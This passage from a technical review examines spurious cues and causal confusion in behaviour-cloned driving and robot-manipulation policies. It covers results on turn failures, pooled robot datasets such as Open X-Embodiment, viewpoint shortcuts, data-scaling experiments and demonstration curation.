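*Commit2Drive* (2026) reports a larger test on another model, SimLingo. When the researchers forced its written commentary to state a particular decision, such as stopping or speeding up, the planned driving matched that decision in 32% of cases on average. Yet SimLingo followed direct instructions to stop, slow down or speed up at least 94% of the time, so language could affect its driving even though its own commentary mostly did not. A model's verbal answers can also be less accurate than its driving. When ORION had to decide whether to give way, its planned path matched the expert's decision in 80% of frames, while its verbal answer matched it in 49%.

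A model may therefore wrongly name a parked car as a reason to slow down but drive past it without slowing, or give the right answer but brake for the wrong reason. CausalDriveBench includes 1,000 test paths for altered scenes, but it describes the alterations in words and leaves the camera images unchanged. If the text mentions a red light but the cameras show a green one, a planner that keeps going is not clearly making a mistake. To learn which cues affect the steering, researchers have to change the images themselves.

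How much a driving model appears to rely on vision can depend on whether it is tested on recordings or in closed-loop driving. *Does Visual Information Play a Decisive Role in Vision-Language-Action Model Driving Behavior?* (He, Lu and colleagues, 2026) found this difference in a model with 3 billion parameters by degrading or removing its camera image.

### Why do leading models fail at ordinary turns?

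*LaWanle* (Gao, Gao et al., 2026) tested six released models, including Alpamayo, on 269 right-angle turns in three photorealistic simulators. On recorded turns, the four models with open-loop scores produced acceptable plans 86% to 95% of the time. In closed loop, the six models completed an average of 36% of the turns. Failures per kilometre were 1.4 to 7.4 times as frequent in turns as on straight road, though the paper has no straight-road measurement for Alpamayo.

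Most of their evidence points to poor recovery from small errors. In one simulator, they tested every turn from eight slightly different starting positions, and the same model often succeeded from one position and failed from another. The successful and failed runs looked alike until the car entered the junction, where the car's heading drifted in the failed runs.

Two interventions support this account. Rotating the car by 4 degrees at the junction entry made three models fail between 18% and 32% of the turns they otherwise completed, while shifting it sideways by 5 centimetres had almost no effect. Gao and colleagues also took 71 failed turns and rotated each plan by the car's current heading error, usually less than 2 degrees. This made 36 of them succeed, compared with three when the same correction was applied in a random direction.

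This failure is closer to compounding error than to causal confusion, since the models planned turns well from positions that human drivers had reached. Gao and colleagues don't establish what inside the networks makes the correction too small. Reliance on a spurious cue could contribute, but their interventions don't identify one.

WA-JEPA often drives straight on when commanded to turn, and switching its command from left to right moved the end of its planned path by less than one degree. In its training data, 78% of turns were already visible in the car's past motion, so the model rarely needed the command. When it was given the command "straight" during recorded turns, it still planned the turn in 279 of 300 cases. Relying on past motion fails at a junction where the road also continues ahead, because only the command determines which way to go.

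DrivoR, the other exception, follows its command only at low speed. Human drivers slow down before they turn, so low speed accompanies turning in the recordings. Gao and colleagues took 110 turns that DrivoR had missed and lowered the model's speed reading to 2 m/s without slowing the car. DrivoR then turned in 63 cases and completed the turn in 33. When they instead raised the reading by the same amount, it completed one turn. This is the clearest case of causal confusion in the study, because only the speed reading changed. Missed turns made up about two thirds of WA-JEPA's failures in that simulator and half of DrivoR's. The other models mostly left the road or stalled. Alpamayo stalled in more than half of its failures there, which resembles the inertia problem, but a car can stall for other reasons.

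Gao and colleagues also trained a driving policy, and one attempt to improve it gave it a new cue to respond to. They pushed the car off its line near junctions and added demonstrations of it returning to that line. The policy then recovered from 23 of 27 such pushes, compared with 14 for a version trained equally long without the new data. But its ordinary turns did not improve, and in one simulator they got worse.

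The policy had learned to find its way back by following the route line in its input, which was accurate in the new demonstrations. Another simulator supplies routes that can lie metres outside the lane at corners. Of 12 turns there that the policy had driven cleanly before the extra training, it managed only 2 afterwards. When Gao and colleagues supplied an accurate route, it managed 11. The new demonstrations had varied the car's position but not the accuracy of the route. Another version, trained with deliberately shifted routes, depended less on the line but turned no better overall than a version trained for equally long without them.

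### What can a working fleet show?

Waymo's cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers over more than 270 million driverless miles, according to a Waymo analysis that Fortune reported in November 2026. That same month, California barred the cars from freeways after several had entered a section closed for construction. Neither the crash rate nor the freeway incidents show which cues the cars respond to.

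A low crash rate does mean that spurious cues cause limited harm where the fleet operates. It provides little evidence about pure imitation, because it reflects the performance of the whole vehicle. Even the research policy that Baniodeh and colleagues tested at Waymo relied on a separate perception system and a hand-written rule for choosing a plan. Alpamayo isn't a pure imitator either. According to Chembu and colleagues, its training included reinforcement learning with a reward that took collisions into account.

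Such additions can make a learned policy look better than it is. Gao and colleagues' own policy, for example, has a layer of hand-written rules that sets the speed. Without that layer, its overall score in one simulator fell from 0.91 to 0.79, but it completed about as many turns as before. The higher score was therefore partly due to the rules, not to what the policy had learned.

Incidents are just as hard to interpret from outside the company. A car that enters a closed freeway may have failed to detect the cones, or its map may have shown the road as open. Or a cloned policy may have detected the closure and kept going because cars on freeways nearly always keep going. Only the last case would be causal confusion. The company could tell these cases apart by replaying the sensor data, checking whether the system had detected the closure, and then changing only the suspected cue.

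To find out whether more data cures the fault, a company with a large fleet could train one network design on 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 hours of its recordings, without rules or reinforcement learning. Each version would drive the same pairs of scenes, with and without a stationary obstacle, at several approach speeds that all leave enough room to brake. This avoids the ambiguity about speed, since a sound planner would stop short of the obstacle at all of them. If more hours help, the versions trained on more hours should collide less often at the higher speeds without braking more on the empty road. A second series could keep the total hours fixed but include more recordings of cars braking for stationary objects, which would separate the effect of variety from that of volume. Running the complete vehicle software through the same scenes would show how much of any remaining fault the rules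 and the other training hide.

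## Do robot datasets pooled from many laboratories remove spurious cues?

Pooling datasets removes a spurious cue only if the laboratories' recordings overlap, so that the same cue appears with different tasks. In the largest public pool, the recordings hardly overlap, and policies trained on it can use how a scene looks to decide which task to do.

A robotics laboratory typically records a few tasks with one robot, one table and one or two fixed cameras, so every recording of those tasks shows the same table from the same angles. Other laboratories have different tables and camera angles, so it seems reasonable to hope that combining enough datasets will cancel out such coincidences.

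In *Open X-Embodiment*, O'Neill, Rehman and colleagues (2023) combined 60 existing datasets from 34 laboratories into one with more than a million episodes (recordings of single attempts at a task) from 22 kinds of robot. They accepted that each dataset might be too narrow on its own, but hoped that the combined data would cover more of the variation in robots and environments.

### What the first pooled policies gained

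The first experiments were encouraging. O'Neill and colleagues trained two existing policy designs on the data then available, which came from nine robot arms, and ran 3,600 trials on six robots. On five robots with little data of their own, the smaller policy, RT-1-X (35 million parameters), averaged a success rate 50% higher than the methods the laboratories had developed for their own data. It beat those methods on four of the five robots.

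On robots that already had large datasets, only a much larger network, RT-2-X, performed as well as models trained on each robot's own data. RT-2-X has 55 billion parameters and was also trained on images and text from the web.

| Success rate | RT-1, trained on this dataset only | RT-1-X, pooled data | RT-2-X, pooled data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bridge tasks, tested at Stanford | 40% | 27% | 50% |
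| Bridge tasks, tested at Berkeley | 30% | 27% | 30% |
| Google robot tasks | 92% | 73% | 91% |

The best evidence of transfer came from tasks whose objects and skills were missing from the Google robot's data but present in Bridge, a dataset recorded with a different arm. A model trained on the Google robot's data alone succeeded in 27.3% of these trials, while RT-2-X, trained on the pooled data, succeeded in 75.8%. When O'Neill and colleagues left Bridge out of the pool, RT-2-X's success rate fell to 42.8%, so about two thirds of the gain depended on that one dataset.

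Pooling did not improve performance in another test, which used unfamiliar objects, backgrounds and surroundings. The model without pooled data scored 62% and RT-2-X scored 61%. O'Neill and colleagues had expected this because web pretraining had already made the original model good at such tests. But the result is no evidence that data from the extra laboratories made the policy less sensitive to backgrounds.

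Training on the pooled data also rewards a policy for recognising which laboratory an image comes from. O'Neill and colleagues did not align the robots' coordinate frames, and the same output could specify a position on one robot and a speed on another. A policy therefore has to infer the set-up from the image to produce the right output. This is a legitimate use of the scene's appearance, but a policy that can identify the laboratory can also use it to infer the task.

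### The spoon and the coke can

Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, showed that this happens in three policies trained on the pool. They tested the policies in SIMPLER, a simulator with realistic versions of the Bridge scenes and the Google robot's scenes. When given an instruction from Bridge, to put a spoon on a towel, all three consistently went to pick up a can of coke, a task found only in the Google robot's data. Poor control of the arm would not easily explain this error, because the policies were carrying out a different task from their training data.

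To find out why, Xing and colleagues analysed a selection of 27 datasets from the pool that several well-known policies had used for training. They ran the first image of each episode through two pretrained vision networks, which turned it into a list of numbers, or vector, scaled to length 1. They then measured the diversity within each part of the pool:

diversity = 1 / average of exp(−*t* × *d*²)

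Here *d* is the distance between the vectors of two images drawn at random from the part, and *t* sets how close two images must be to count as similar. If all the images are identical, diversity is 1. Disparity has the same form, but the two images come from different parts.

Every part was far less diverse than the photograph collections used to train vision models. Even DROID, which was recorded in 564 scenes to increase variety, was several orders of magnitude less diverse. The exponential makes this gap look larger than it is. At *t* = 20, the value used for the comparison, a thousandfold difference in diversity can come from a difference of only 0.35 in *d*², which ranges from 0 to 4. Near-identical pairs also dominate the average, so the measurement mainly shows that robot datasets contain many almost identical opening images.

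The robot datasets also form separate clusters on a map of image similarity, with little between them, while the photograph collections intermingle. Xing and colleagues call this fragmentation. The disparity score is harder to interpret on its own because it depends on *t*. Because nearly all the robot datasets show indoor tabletops, they look more alike than the photograph collections when *t* is small. With a large *t*, which counts only close matches, they look less alike than the photograph collections.

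The parts of the pool have few tasks in common. Of 182,158 tasks, only 165 occur in more than one part, and most parts have fewer than ten tasks.

Some of the individual datasets are also fragmented internally. In one from Berkeley, people's activity changed the background over the weeks of recording while the tasks also changed, so particular backgrounds accompany particular tasks. One from Carnegie Mellon consists of separate scenes, each with its own tasks. The lighting in the Language Table dataset also changed from time to time, but independently of the tasks, so it created no spurious cue.

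### How much a viewpoint reveals about the task

Xing and colleagues use information theory to show how such a structure produces spurious cues. Let *u* be the factors that should determine the action, such as the object and the instruction, and let *v* be an irrelevant factor, such as the camera viewpoint. The entropy H of a factor is the average number of yes-or-no answers, or bits, needed to identify its value. If *v* is one of four equally common viewpoints, its entropy is 2 bits. The mutual information I(*u*, *v*) is the number of bits we learn about one factor by knowing the other.

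Proposition 3.1 covers a dataset made of two equal-sized parts that share no tasks or viewpoints. Within each part, task and viewpoint are independent.

1. To identify a task in the pool, one bit is needed for the part, followed by the bits needed to find the task within that part. So H(*u*) = 1 + ½[H(*u*₁) + H(*u*₂)], and the same holds for *v*.
2. The viewpoint reveals which part an episode comes from. It reveals nothing else about the task, because the two are independent within a part. So I(*u*, *v*) = 1 bit.
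3. Normalised mutual information is 2I(*u*, *v*) / [H(*u*) + H(*v*)]. If C is the sum of the four entropies within the parts, this equals 2 / (2 + C/2), or

normalised information = 4 / (C + 4)

If each part has one task and one viewpoint, C is 0 and the result is 1, so the viewpoint determines the task completely. If each part has four equally common tasks and four equally common viewpoints, C is 8 and the result is 0.33.

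Xing and colleagues conclude that more diversity within the parts weakens the spurious correlation. But only the normalised figure falls. The unnormalised information stays at 1 bit whatever C is, so the viewpoint still identifies the part in every episode. More diversity does make the viewpoint less useful for choosing an action. With four tasks in each part, the viewpoint narrows eight tasks to four, and a policy must use the instruction or the objects to choose among those.

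The formula does not include the number of episodes, so recording each task ten times as often does not change the result. Adding more laboratories can make the problem worse. With 27 equal parts that share nothing, the viewpoint carries log₂ 27, or about 4.75, bits of information.

| Contents of the pool | Information about the task | Normalised | Tasks left once the viewpoint is known |
|---|---|---|---|
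| 2 parts, each with 1 task and 1 viewpoint | 1 bit | 1 | 1 of 2 |
| 2 parts, each with 4 tasks and 4 viewpoints | 1 bit | 0.33 | 4 of 8 |
| 27 parts, each with 4 tasks and 4 viewpoints | 4.75 bits | 0.70 | 4 of 108 |

Proposition 3.2 adds the case in which the parts share some tasks or viewpoints:

normalised information ≤ 1 − C / (C + 4 − S)

S is the sum of four fractions, two from each part: the fraction of episodes whose task also occurs in the other part, and the fraction whose viewpoint does. If the parts share no tasks or viewpoints, S is 0 and the bound equals the earlier formula. S reaches 4 when they share all of them, and the bound is then zero, so the correlation should be gone.

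The general idea is right, but the bound is wrong because S ignores how often each shared value occurs. Suppose both laboratories use the same two tasks and the same two viewpoints. The first task and the first viewpoint each occur in 90% of one laboratory's episodes and 10% of the other's. S is then 4 and the bound is 0, but the true normalised information is about 0.32. In the pooled data, a learner that guesses the task from the viewpoint is right 82% of the time. So a few shared examples are not enough to remove the correlation, though they can still give a learner evidence against the cue. The correlation disappears if the tasks, or the viewpoints, occur in the same proportions in both laboratories' data.

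The formulas also don't explain why a policy would prefer the scene to the instruction when both identify the task. Xing and colleagues suggest that the preference depends on how far apart the different parts of the pool are in each input. Their instructions are similar, mostly about picking things up and putting them down, but their images are very different. In a linear model, moving the viewpoints of two parts ten times further apart makes the first training step towards the viewpoint cue about ten times larger. Similarly, the linear model of Puli and colleagues relied on an unreliable input because its scale was ten times larger.

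### Controlled tests in a simulator

Xing and colleagues tested these ideas in LIBERO, a simulator in which a robot arm puts a bowl on a red plate. Ten tasks differ in where the bowl starts, and each instruction names that place. The camera can move through a 100-degree arc. In training, Xing and colleagues showed one group of tasks only from one range of viewpoints and another group only from a different range. They swapped the ranges in the tests.

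The researchers compared three policies. Diffusion Policy receives images but no instructions. MiniVLA is a vision-language-action model with fewer than a billion parameters, which they trained from scratch. They also fine-tuned π0, which was already pretrained on large robot datasets. Each task had 200 demonstrations.

Besides the success rate, they reported a score for the degree of shortcut learning. People watched a video of each trial and scored it 1 if the robot clearly did the task associated with the viewpoint, 0.5 if its behaviour was mixed or unclear, and 0 if it tried to follow the instruction, even unsuccessfully.

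All three policies relied less on the viewpoint when each part covered a wider range of viewpoints or when the two ranges were closer together. When the ranges were narrow and far apart, the policies relied on the viewpoint completely and never succeeded in the swapped tests. As the ranges widened or moved closer together, the policies stopped doing the wrong task before they began to succeed at the right one. A policy's reliance on a spurious cue can therefore fall while its success rate is still zero.

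Adding more bowl positions to each part helped the two policies that received instructions. It did not help Diffusion Policy, which received no instruction and had to infer from the image alone that the bowl's position mattered and the viewpoint did not.

These curves show that diversity and distance can determine whether a policy relies on a spurious cue. They don't show how strong the effect is in ordinary datasets, because Xing and colleagues deliberately chose viewpoints around the point where behaviour changed, separately for each policy.

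Extra variety can do harm when it makes a spurious cue more informative. Xing and colleagues increased the number of viewpoints from two to ten but gave each of the ten tasks its own viewpoint, and MiniVLA's success in new combinations of task and viewpoint fell to zero. Each viewpoint had previously been shared by five tasks, but now it identified the task exactly, which raised the information it carried about the task from 1 bit to 3.3 bits.

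### Demonstrations that connect the parts

If fragmentation is the problem, adding a little data that connects the dataset's separate parts should help. Xing and colleagues tested this on a real robot arm. They fine-tuned π0 on 20 demonstrations of putting a tissue bag on a plate, all recorded by the left camera, and 20 of doing the same with a snack bag, all recorded by the right camera. Both bags were always on the table. When they swapped the cameras, the policy often picked up the bag that had been paired with the camera in use during training.

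They then tried two remedies. In the first, they added demonstrations with a third object, recorded from both cameras. In the second, they used an image-generating model to recreate each existing picture from the other camera's angle, without making new recordings.

| Training data | Degree of shortcut learning | Success with swapped cameras |
|---|---|---|
| Original demonstrations | 0.6 | 0.2 |
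| With the third object from both cameras | 0 | 0.75 |
| With synthetic viewpoints | 0.15 | 0.55 |

Adding the third object worked even though it did not strictly rule out the old rule. The new recordings never showed the tissue bag from the right or the snack bag from the left, so a policy could still fit all the data by following the instruction for the third object and the viewpoint for the other two. If the third object made up half of each part of the data, the viewpoint's information about the target object would fall only from 1 bit to half a bit. But taking the object named in the instruction works for all three objects and is simpler than a rule with an exception, so the tendency of networks to learn simple rules may have helped here.

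Xing and colleagues ran only ten trials per condition, so the difference between 0.75 and 0.55 could be due to chance, but chance is unlikely to explain the improvement from 0.2 to 0.75. They do not report a comparison with the same number of extra demonstrations that do not connect the two parts. They also do not say that the human scorers were unaware of which policy they were watching.

In a separate test, objects were swapped between images by computer. The real-robot policy had learned to associate a banana or a watermelon with a particular camera and tablecloth. With the swaps, its shortcut score fell from 0.8 to 0.25, while the score in SIMPLER fell less, from 1.0 to 0.68.

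They have not repaired the full pool in this way and retrained a policy on it, so their explanation of the coke-can error is an inference from the structure of the data and from small experiments. They acknowledge that they cannot tell which features the large policies use.

Another group has since repeated the LIBERO viewpoint test with a different policy and found the same failure (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026, *Disentangling Spurious Correlations in Vision-Language-Action Models via Predicting Domain-Invariant Latent Lookahead*). Their ordinary cloned policy never succeeded with swapped viewpoints and had a shortcut score of 0.73.

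They then trained the policy to predict a description of the motion in the next few moments along with its actions. The description came from a separate network, which they had trained on pairs of video clips that showed the same motion with a different camera angle, background or image quality, so that it would describe the motion but not the appearance. Success rose to 0.58 and the shortcut score fell to 0.05. Another version, trained on the same altered clips but predicting a description that still included appearance, never succeeded and had a shortcut score of 0.65.

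Kim and colleagues confirmed in a further test that the altered clips alone were not enough. They gave the ordinary policy the same clips and compared it with their own when the camera, lighting, background and image noise changed. Both policies succeeded about 82% of the time in unchanged scenes, but with the changes the ordinary policy succeeded 38.2% of the time and theirs 69.1%.

The altered clips came from other robots and tasks, and the final LIBERO demonstrations still paired each task with its own viewpoints. That may be why the clips helped less than the synthetic viewpoints in Xing and colleagues' experiment, which changed the demonstrations that contained the spurious cue.

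### Connecting different robots

The robot itself can help identify a scene. In *OXE-AugE*, Ji, Polavaram and colleagues (2025) note that four types of robot account for over 85% of the real episodes in Open X-Embodiment, and that most of its datasets pair one robot with one fixed environment. In 16 of these datasets, they replaced the robot in each image with a simulated robot of another type making the same motion. Using nine replacement robots, they produced more than 4 million episodes.

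Training on these images raised the success of π0 and OpenVLA, another widely used policy, by 24% to 45% on unseen combinations of arm and gripper. In simulation, it also helped policies on the original robot when the lighting changed or something blocked part of the view. The new episodes show the same tasks and scenes with different robots and add no new human behaviour. This weakens the link between the robot and the task or scene. Ji and colleagues did not run a swapped-cue test, so the gains may have other causes as well.

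A policy can safely ignore the background, but the right motion often depends on the gripper. Yang, Finn and Sadigh (2026), in *Data Analogies Enable Efficient Cross-Embodiment Transfer*, found that a policy needs different data to handle changes in each. They adapted π0.5, the successor to π0, to a new robot with only 50 demonstrations of its own. More varied viewpoints and appearances in the data from other robots raised success steadily, by an average of 17%. More varied grippers barely helped, raising success from 42% to 44%.

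In paired demonstrations, two robots do the same task in the same scene, and software aligns their motions in time. When the gripper changed, paired data gave success rates 23% higher on average than unpaired data. Yang and colleagues then replaced 40% of the samples from Open X-Embodiment with paired ones, keeping the total number the same. Average success rose by 19% in simulation and 22.5% on real robots.

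Yang and colleagues also tried to transfer two Bridge tasks to other robots. With Bridge data alone, the robots failed every time. With paired demonstrations added, the robots put a strawberry in a pot in up to 75% of trials and stacked blocks in up to 65%. All the real-robot experiments took place in two buildings, and they measured success, not reliance on spurious cues. Still, as in the result with the third object, a modest amount of connecting data made a large dataset from elsewhere useful.

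### Do newer models benefit more from pooling?

Results since RT-X have been mixed. Sridhar, Gao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Cross-Embodiment Transfer via Behavior-Aligned Representations* that policies trained on pooled data often do not significantly outperform policies trained only on the target robot's data. In their simulations, data from other robots helped more when the policy also learned to predict things that look similar for every robot, such as the gripper's path across the image. On most tasks, learning these predictions raised success by 5 points without data from other robots, and by 19 points with 3,000 demonstrations per task from three other robots.

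Shi, Chen and colleagues (2025) found in *Is Diversity All You Need for Scalable Robotic Manipulation?* that pretraining data may not need to include many kinds of robot. A model pretrained on consistent data from a single robot adapted to other robots at least as well as models pretrained on Open X-Embodiment, even though that pooled dataset included the robots used in the tests. The two datasets also differ in quality and in how people recorded them, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of pooling.

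Shi and colleagues also note that OpenVLA improved when its developers removed DROID from the training data. This fits poorly with the fragmentation account, because DROID's creators deliberately recorded in many places. OpenVLA may have been too small to learn from such varied data, as RT-1-X apparently was.

Other recent results favour pooling. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) tested each robot on tasks recorded only on another robot. Its model, trained on data from several robots with a special method for transferring motions, did far better than models trained on one robot. According to *Emergence of Human to Robot Transfer in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025), models also learn more from recordings of people if they were pretrained on more scenes, tasks and robots. *WLA³* (2026) cites π0.7, a later model in the π0 series, as able to control a new robot without further training. But *LAP*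 (2026) still lists transfer between robots as a significant limitation of leading models.

These successes don't necessarily contradict Xing and colleagues, who note that π0.5 and an earlier Gemini Robotics model largely avoided Open X-Embodiment. The models' developers collected data while deliberately holding some factors fixed and varying others. That fits the fragmentation account but doesn't test it, because the companies' models also differ from the academic ones in size, training method and amount of data.

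## How much does recording in more places and with more objects help?

Recording a task in many places, each with a different object, can produce a robot policy that succeeds about 90% of the time in new places. Recording it more often in the same few places helps much less. The best evidence is *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (Lin, Hu and colleagues, 2024), which varied the places, the objects and the number of demonstrations separately.

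They used a hand-held gripper that records a person's movements for a robot to copy. One task was to pour water from a bottle into a mug and put the bottle on a red coaster. The other was to pick up a computer mouse and set it on its pad, facing forward. For each task they made three collections, with about 120 demonstrations per object or place:

- 32 objects in one place
- one object in 32 places
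- 32 places, each with its own object

They then trained policies on 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32 of the objects or places, using between a thirty-second and all of the demonstrations. They tested every policy on objects or places absent from training. To avoid favouring any policy, the testers drew policies at random and started each from the same positions.

With eight training objects, policies scored above 0.8 out of 1 on new objects, and with 32 they scored above 0.9. New places were harder than new objects. In all three collections, the shortfall from a perfect score fell roughly as a power law as the number of objects or places grew. Lin and colleagues extended a curve fitted to only six points to predict that a score of 0.99 on the mouse task would take 1,191 places, each with its own object. The score with 32 places was 0.933, so by that estimate, cutting the shortfall from about 0.07 to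 0.01 would take 37 times as many places.

Collecting more demonstrations in each place soon stopped helping. With 8, 16 and 32 places, scores levelled off at about 400, 800 and 1,600 demonstrations, or about 50 per place. For the same total number of demonstrations, spreading them over more places still raised the score.

Lin and colleagues then applied this recipe to two new tasks, folding a towel and unplugging a charger. Four people recorded all the data in one afternoon. In eight new places with new objects, success rates were 85% for pouring, 92.5% for the mouse task, 87.5% for folding the towel and 90% for unplugging the charger. Variety alone was not enough, since the pouring score fell from 0.90 to 0.03 when an untrained vision network replaced the pretrained one.

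### Why a new place is worth more than another recording

Each of these policies did only one task, so the room could not be a cue to the task, unlike in Open X-Embodiment. But it could still be a cue to the right motion. If the coaster always sits next to a scratch on the table, a policy can aim for the scratch instead of the coaster. This coincidence holds in every recording from that table but not at a different table.

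A rough calculation shows how quickly adding rooms rules out coincidental cues. Suppose a feature of the image, such as its brightest patch, has a one-in-four chance of indicating the right motion in all the recordings from a given room, independently of other rooms. Of a million such features, about 250,000 would work as cues in one room. With eight rooms, about 15 would work in all of them, and with 32 rooms, almost certainly none would. Recording ten times as long in each room would not change these numbers.

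The scores rose much more slowly than this. Either real cues tend to recur from room to room, or most of the remaining failures have other causes, such as an awkwardly shaped bottle. The experiment can't separate these explanations or show which cues the policies relied on, because Lin and colleagues let lighting, background, clutter and objects vary together. They did so deliberately, since a robot in an ordinary room faces all of these changes at once, and this makes their success rates more useful in practice.

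### From 3 homes to 104

Black, Brown and colleagues (2025) studied longer household tasks in *π0.5*, a paper from Physical Intelligence, which makes the π0 series. They trained models for wheeled, two-armed robots on recordings from 3, 12, 22, 53, 82 or 104 locations. Every model saw the same number of distinct training samples, so the comparison separates the effect of more locations from the effect of more data.

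The robots then had to put dishes in a sink, put items in a drawer, collect laundry and make a bed in mock rooms that were not in the training data. Average performance generally improved with the number of locations. The model trained on 104 locations did about as well as a control model whose training data included the test rooms.

This result depended on data from other sources. In the first training phase of the full π0.5 model, 97.6% of the examples came from sources other than mobile robots doing housework, including stationary arms, laboratory recordings, and web images and text. A model trained only on the mobile robots' recordings from the 104 locations did much worse, and so did one trained only on recordings from the test rooms. Removing either the stationary arms' recordings from homes or the laboratory recordings also lowered performance significantly. Removing the web data made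 no clear difference to the household tasks but made the model worse at picking out unfamiliar kinds of object.

Xing and colleagues say that π0.5 largely avoided the Open X-Embodiment dataset, but this is true only of the second training phase, which left out the laboratory recordings that included that dataset.

Black and colleagues also tested for one possible shortcut, taking the nearest object regardless of the instruction. They put five objects on a kitchen counter and named the farthest one in the instruction. A policy that always took the nearest object would fail every time, and one that chose at random would be right in 20% of trials. The share of correct choices rose steadily with the number of training locations, and it rose faster for familiar kinds of object. Recording in more homes therefore improved how well the policy followed instructions, but each new home also brought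 new objects, and the test doesn't separate the two effects.

### Instructions that go against habit

π0.7, from April 2026, is the newest general model that Physical Intelligence lists. In *π0.7*, Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026) gave the model instructions that contradicted the habits in its training data. When the recorded robots cleared a table, they put rubbish in the bin and dishes in a tub, so a policy could sort the objects correctly without using the instruction. The researchers asked the robot to put dishes in the bin and rubbish in the tub instead. They also asked it to move food from the microwave to the fridge, although they had collected data only for the other direction.

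π0.7 did much better than π0.5 and π0.6 on both reversed tasks. For the microwave task, it needed help from a separate model that generated pictures of what the scene should look like next. These tests set a cue directly against the instruction, which makes them stronger evidence than success in a new kitchen. But π0.7 also differs from the earlier models in its memory, its training data and the information in its prompts, so the improvement can't be credited to more homes.

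Another experiment did keep the amount of data fixed. Ai and colleagues removed the 20% of the robot data with the greatest variety of tasks, and compared the result with removing a random 20%. Without the varied data, the model did much worse on short, unfamiliar tasks. This supports the case for variety, although the experiment tested variety of tasks, not of places.

Ai and colleagues ranked recordings of laundry folding by quality and speed, then trained models on the best 30%, 50% and 80%, and on all of them. Ordinary models could get worse as lower-ranked recordings were added, but models that also received labels for speed, quality and mistakes kept improving. The labels reveal an otherwise hidden cause of people acting differently in scenes that look alike.

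Success rates were often above 90% on familiar tasks, but were 60% to 80% on unfamiliar tasks and on familiar tasks with a new robot. Ai and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to tell which tasks are really new in a dataset this large.

### Cues that are the same everywhere

A policy can succeed in new places while relying on the wrong cue, if that cue is the same in all of them. The robot that put pens into a holder relied on its arm's position and failed when the table height changed. Most kitchen counters are about the same height, so a robot with that fault could pass tests in many new kitchens.

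Allshire, Singh and colleagues (2026) deliberately kept the surroundings fixed in ABC-130K, the largest open collection of demonstrations recorded by remote control. The dataset, released with *Scalable Behavior Cloning with Open Data, Training, and Evaluation*, contains 3,553 hours of recordings covering 195 tasks. The objects and their starting arrangement vary, but every episode uses the same type of two-armed robot at a table with white walls on three sides. The walls let researchers study fine handling separately from changes of background. Allshire and colleagues report, without figures, that many of their policies also worked outside the walls.

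More data helped with delicate work. On four tasks, including taking a credit card out of a wallet, policies that started from a model pretrained on ABC-130K did better than policies trained from scratch, and those that started from a model trained on a private 7,000-hour collection did better still. Yet even with 7,000 hours, the design that made the most progress on average completed only 2% of trials when turning mugs the right way up, compared with 73.5% when throwing bottles into a bin.

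The copycat problem also persisted at this scale. To keep the movements smooth, the policies receive the last few actions as an input. In one case, the robot failed to grasp a bottle but carried on towards the bin with an empty gripper. When the researchers generated a motion from the same situation without the recent actions, the policy responded to the missed grasp. In T-shirt folding, a policy pretrained on the 7,000 hours completed 5 of 10 trials when it received four recent actions and 8 of 10 when it received one. Ten trials are too few to establish the size of the effect, but the bottle case shows that the recent actions changed the planned motion. Recording in more homes would not make recent actions less predictive of the next one, since people move smoothly in all of them.

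A change of surroundings can create a spurious cue. For a box-folding task, people recorded the original demonstrations inside white walls and the corrections to the robot's mistakes without them. Allshire and colleagues found that training on the corrections alone let the policy exploit this difference, which made it worse. The new background came with new behaviour, much as in Xing and colleagues' experiment, where giving each task its own viewpoint did harm. Results were better when the training data also included the uncorrected parts of the same episodes, which showed ordinary folding without the walls.

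The four projects left different factors unvaried:

| | What varied | What stayed much the same | Test that separated a cue from the cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | Places, objects, starting positions | The task each policy learned, the recording device | None |
| Black and colleagues | Homes, objects, tasks, types of robot | The usual way of doing each household task | Named object farther away than the others |
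| Ai and colleagues | Homes, objects, tasks, robots, quality of work | Habits such as moving food from fridge to microwave | Reversed tasks |
| Allshire and colleagues | Tasks, objects, operators | Robot, camera positions, white walls | Motions generated with and without recent actions |

Only Black and colleagues repeated such a test with different numbers of training locations, and their test covered only one shortcut. Neither Physical Intelligence report includes a test that swaps backgrounds, camera angles or arm readings while keeping the task the same. Success in new homes is therefore good evidence that the models work despite the differences between those homes, but weaker evidence about which inputs they respond to.

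### Removing demonstrations

When the data already contain some counterexamples to a spurious cue, deleting recordings can work as well as adding them. *CUPID* (Agia, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) demonstrated this with the bookshelf robot, which should pull vertically only if another book lies on top. Demonstrations with a white background mostly showed the horizontal pull. In tests, where the background was always white, the policy often pulled horizontally even when that made the upper book fall, and it succeeded in 44% of trials. Removing selected demonstrations and retraining the policy raised its success rate to 84%.

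To choose which demonstrations to remove, they used influence functions, which estimate how a trained network would change if one training example counted for slightly more or less. This avoids retraining the network for every example. The method has four steps:

1. The policy attempts the task several times, and each attempt scores +1 for success or −1 for failure.
2. For every action in an attempt, the method estimates how much each demonstration made that action more likely.
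3. It adds up these effects for each demonstration, weighted by the result of the attempt.
4. The researchers remove the demonstrations with the lowest totals and train a new policy.

influence of a demonstration = average over attempts of (result / number of steps) × (sum of its effects on the actions taken)

A demonstration that encouraged the actions in failed attempts gets a negative score. In the bookshelf task, these were the demonstrations with horizontal pulls against a white background. Suppose 50 demonstrations have a white background, 40 with horizontal pulls and 10 with vertical ones. Deleting 30 horizontal pulls leaves 10 of each, so the white background no longer predicts the motion. Reaching the same balance by adding data would take 30 new vertical pulls against white. Zheng and colleagues took this second approach when they added examples of rare driving manoeuvres.

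Simpler ways of choosing demonstrations did not solve the problem. One method trained classifiers to tell states in failed attempts from states in successful ones. It appeared to associate the stacked book with failure because the book was present when the robot failed, but the book was also what the robot should have responded to. Methods that favoured consistent motions kept the horizontal pulls, because those varied less, and brought almost no improvement.

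The influence method requires the policy's own attempts at the task, and Agia and colleagues used 25 per task on the real robot. The attempts must include situations where the cue misleads the policy. If no test shelf had held a stacked book, the horizontal pulls would have succeeded, and the method would have rated those demonstrations as helpful. However, none of the attempts has to succeed. In another task, the robot had to tuck a recycling bin under a shelf, and a hidden change in the bin's weight made sliding it unreliable. The original policy always slid the bin and always failed. Policies trained on the selected demonstrations, more of which showed the robot lifting the bin, succeeded in 84% to 88% of trials.

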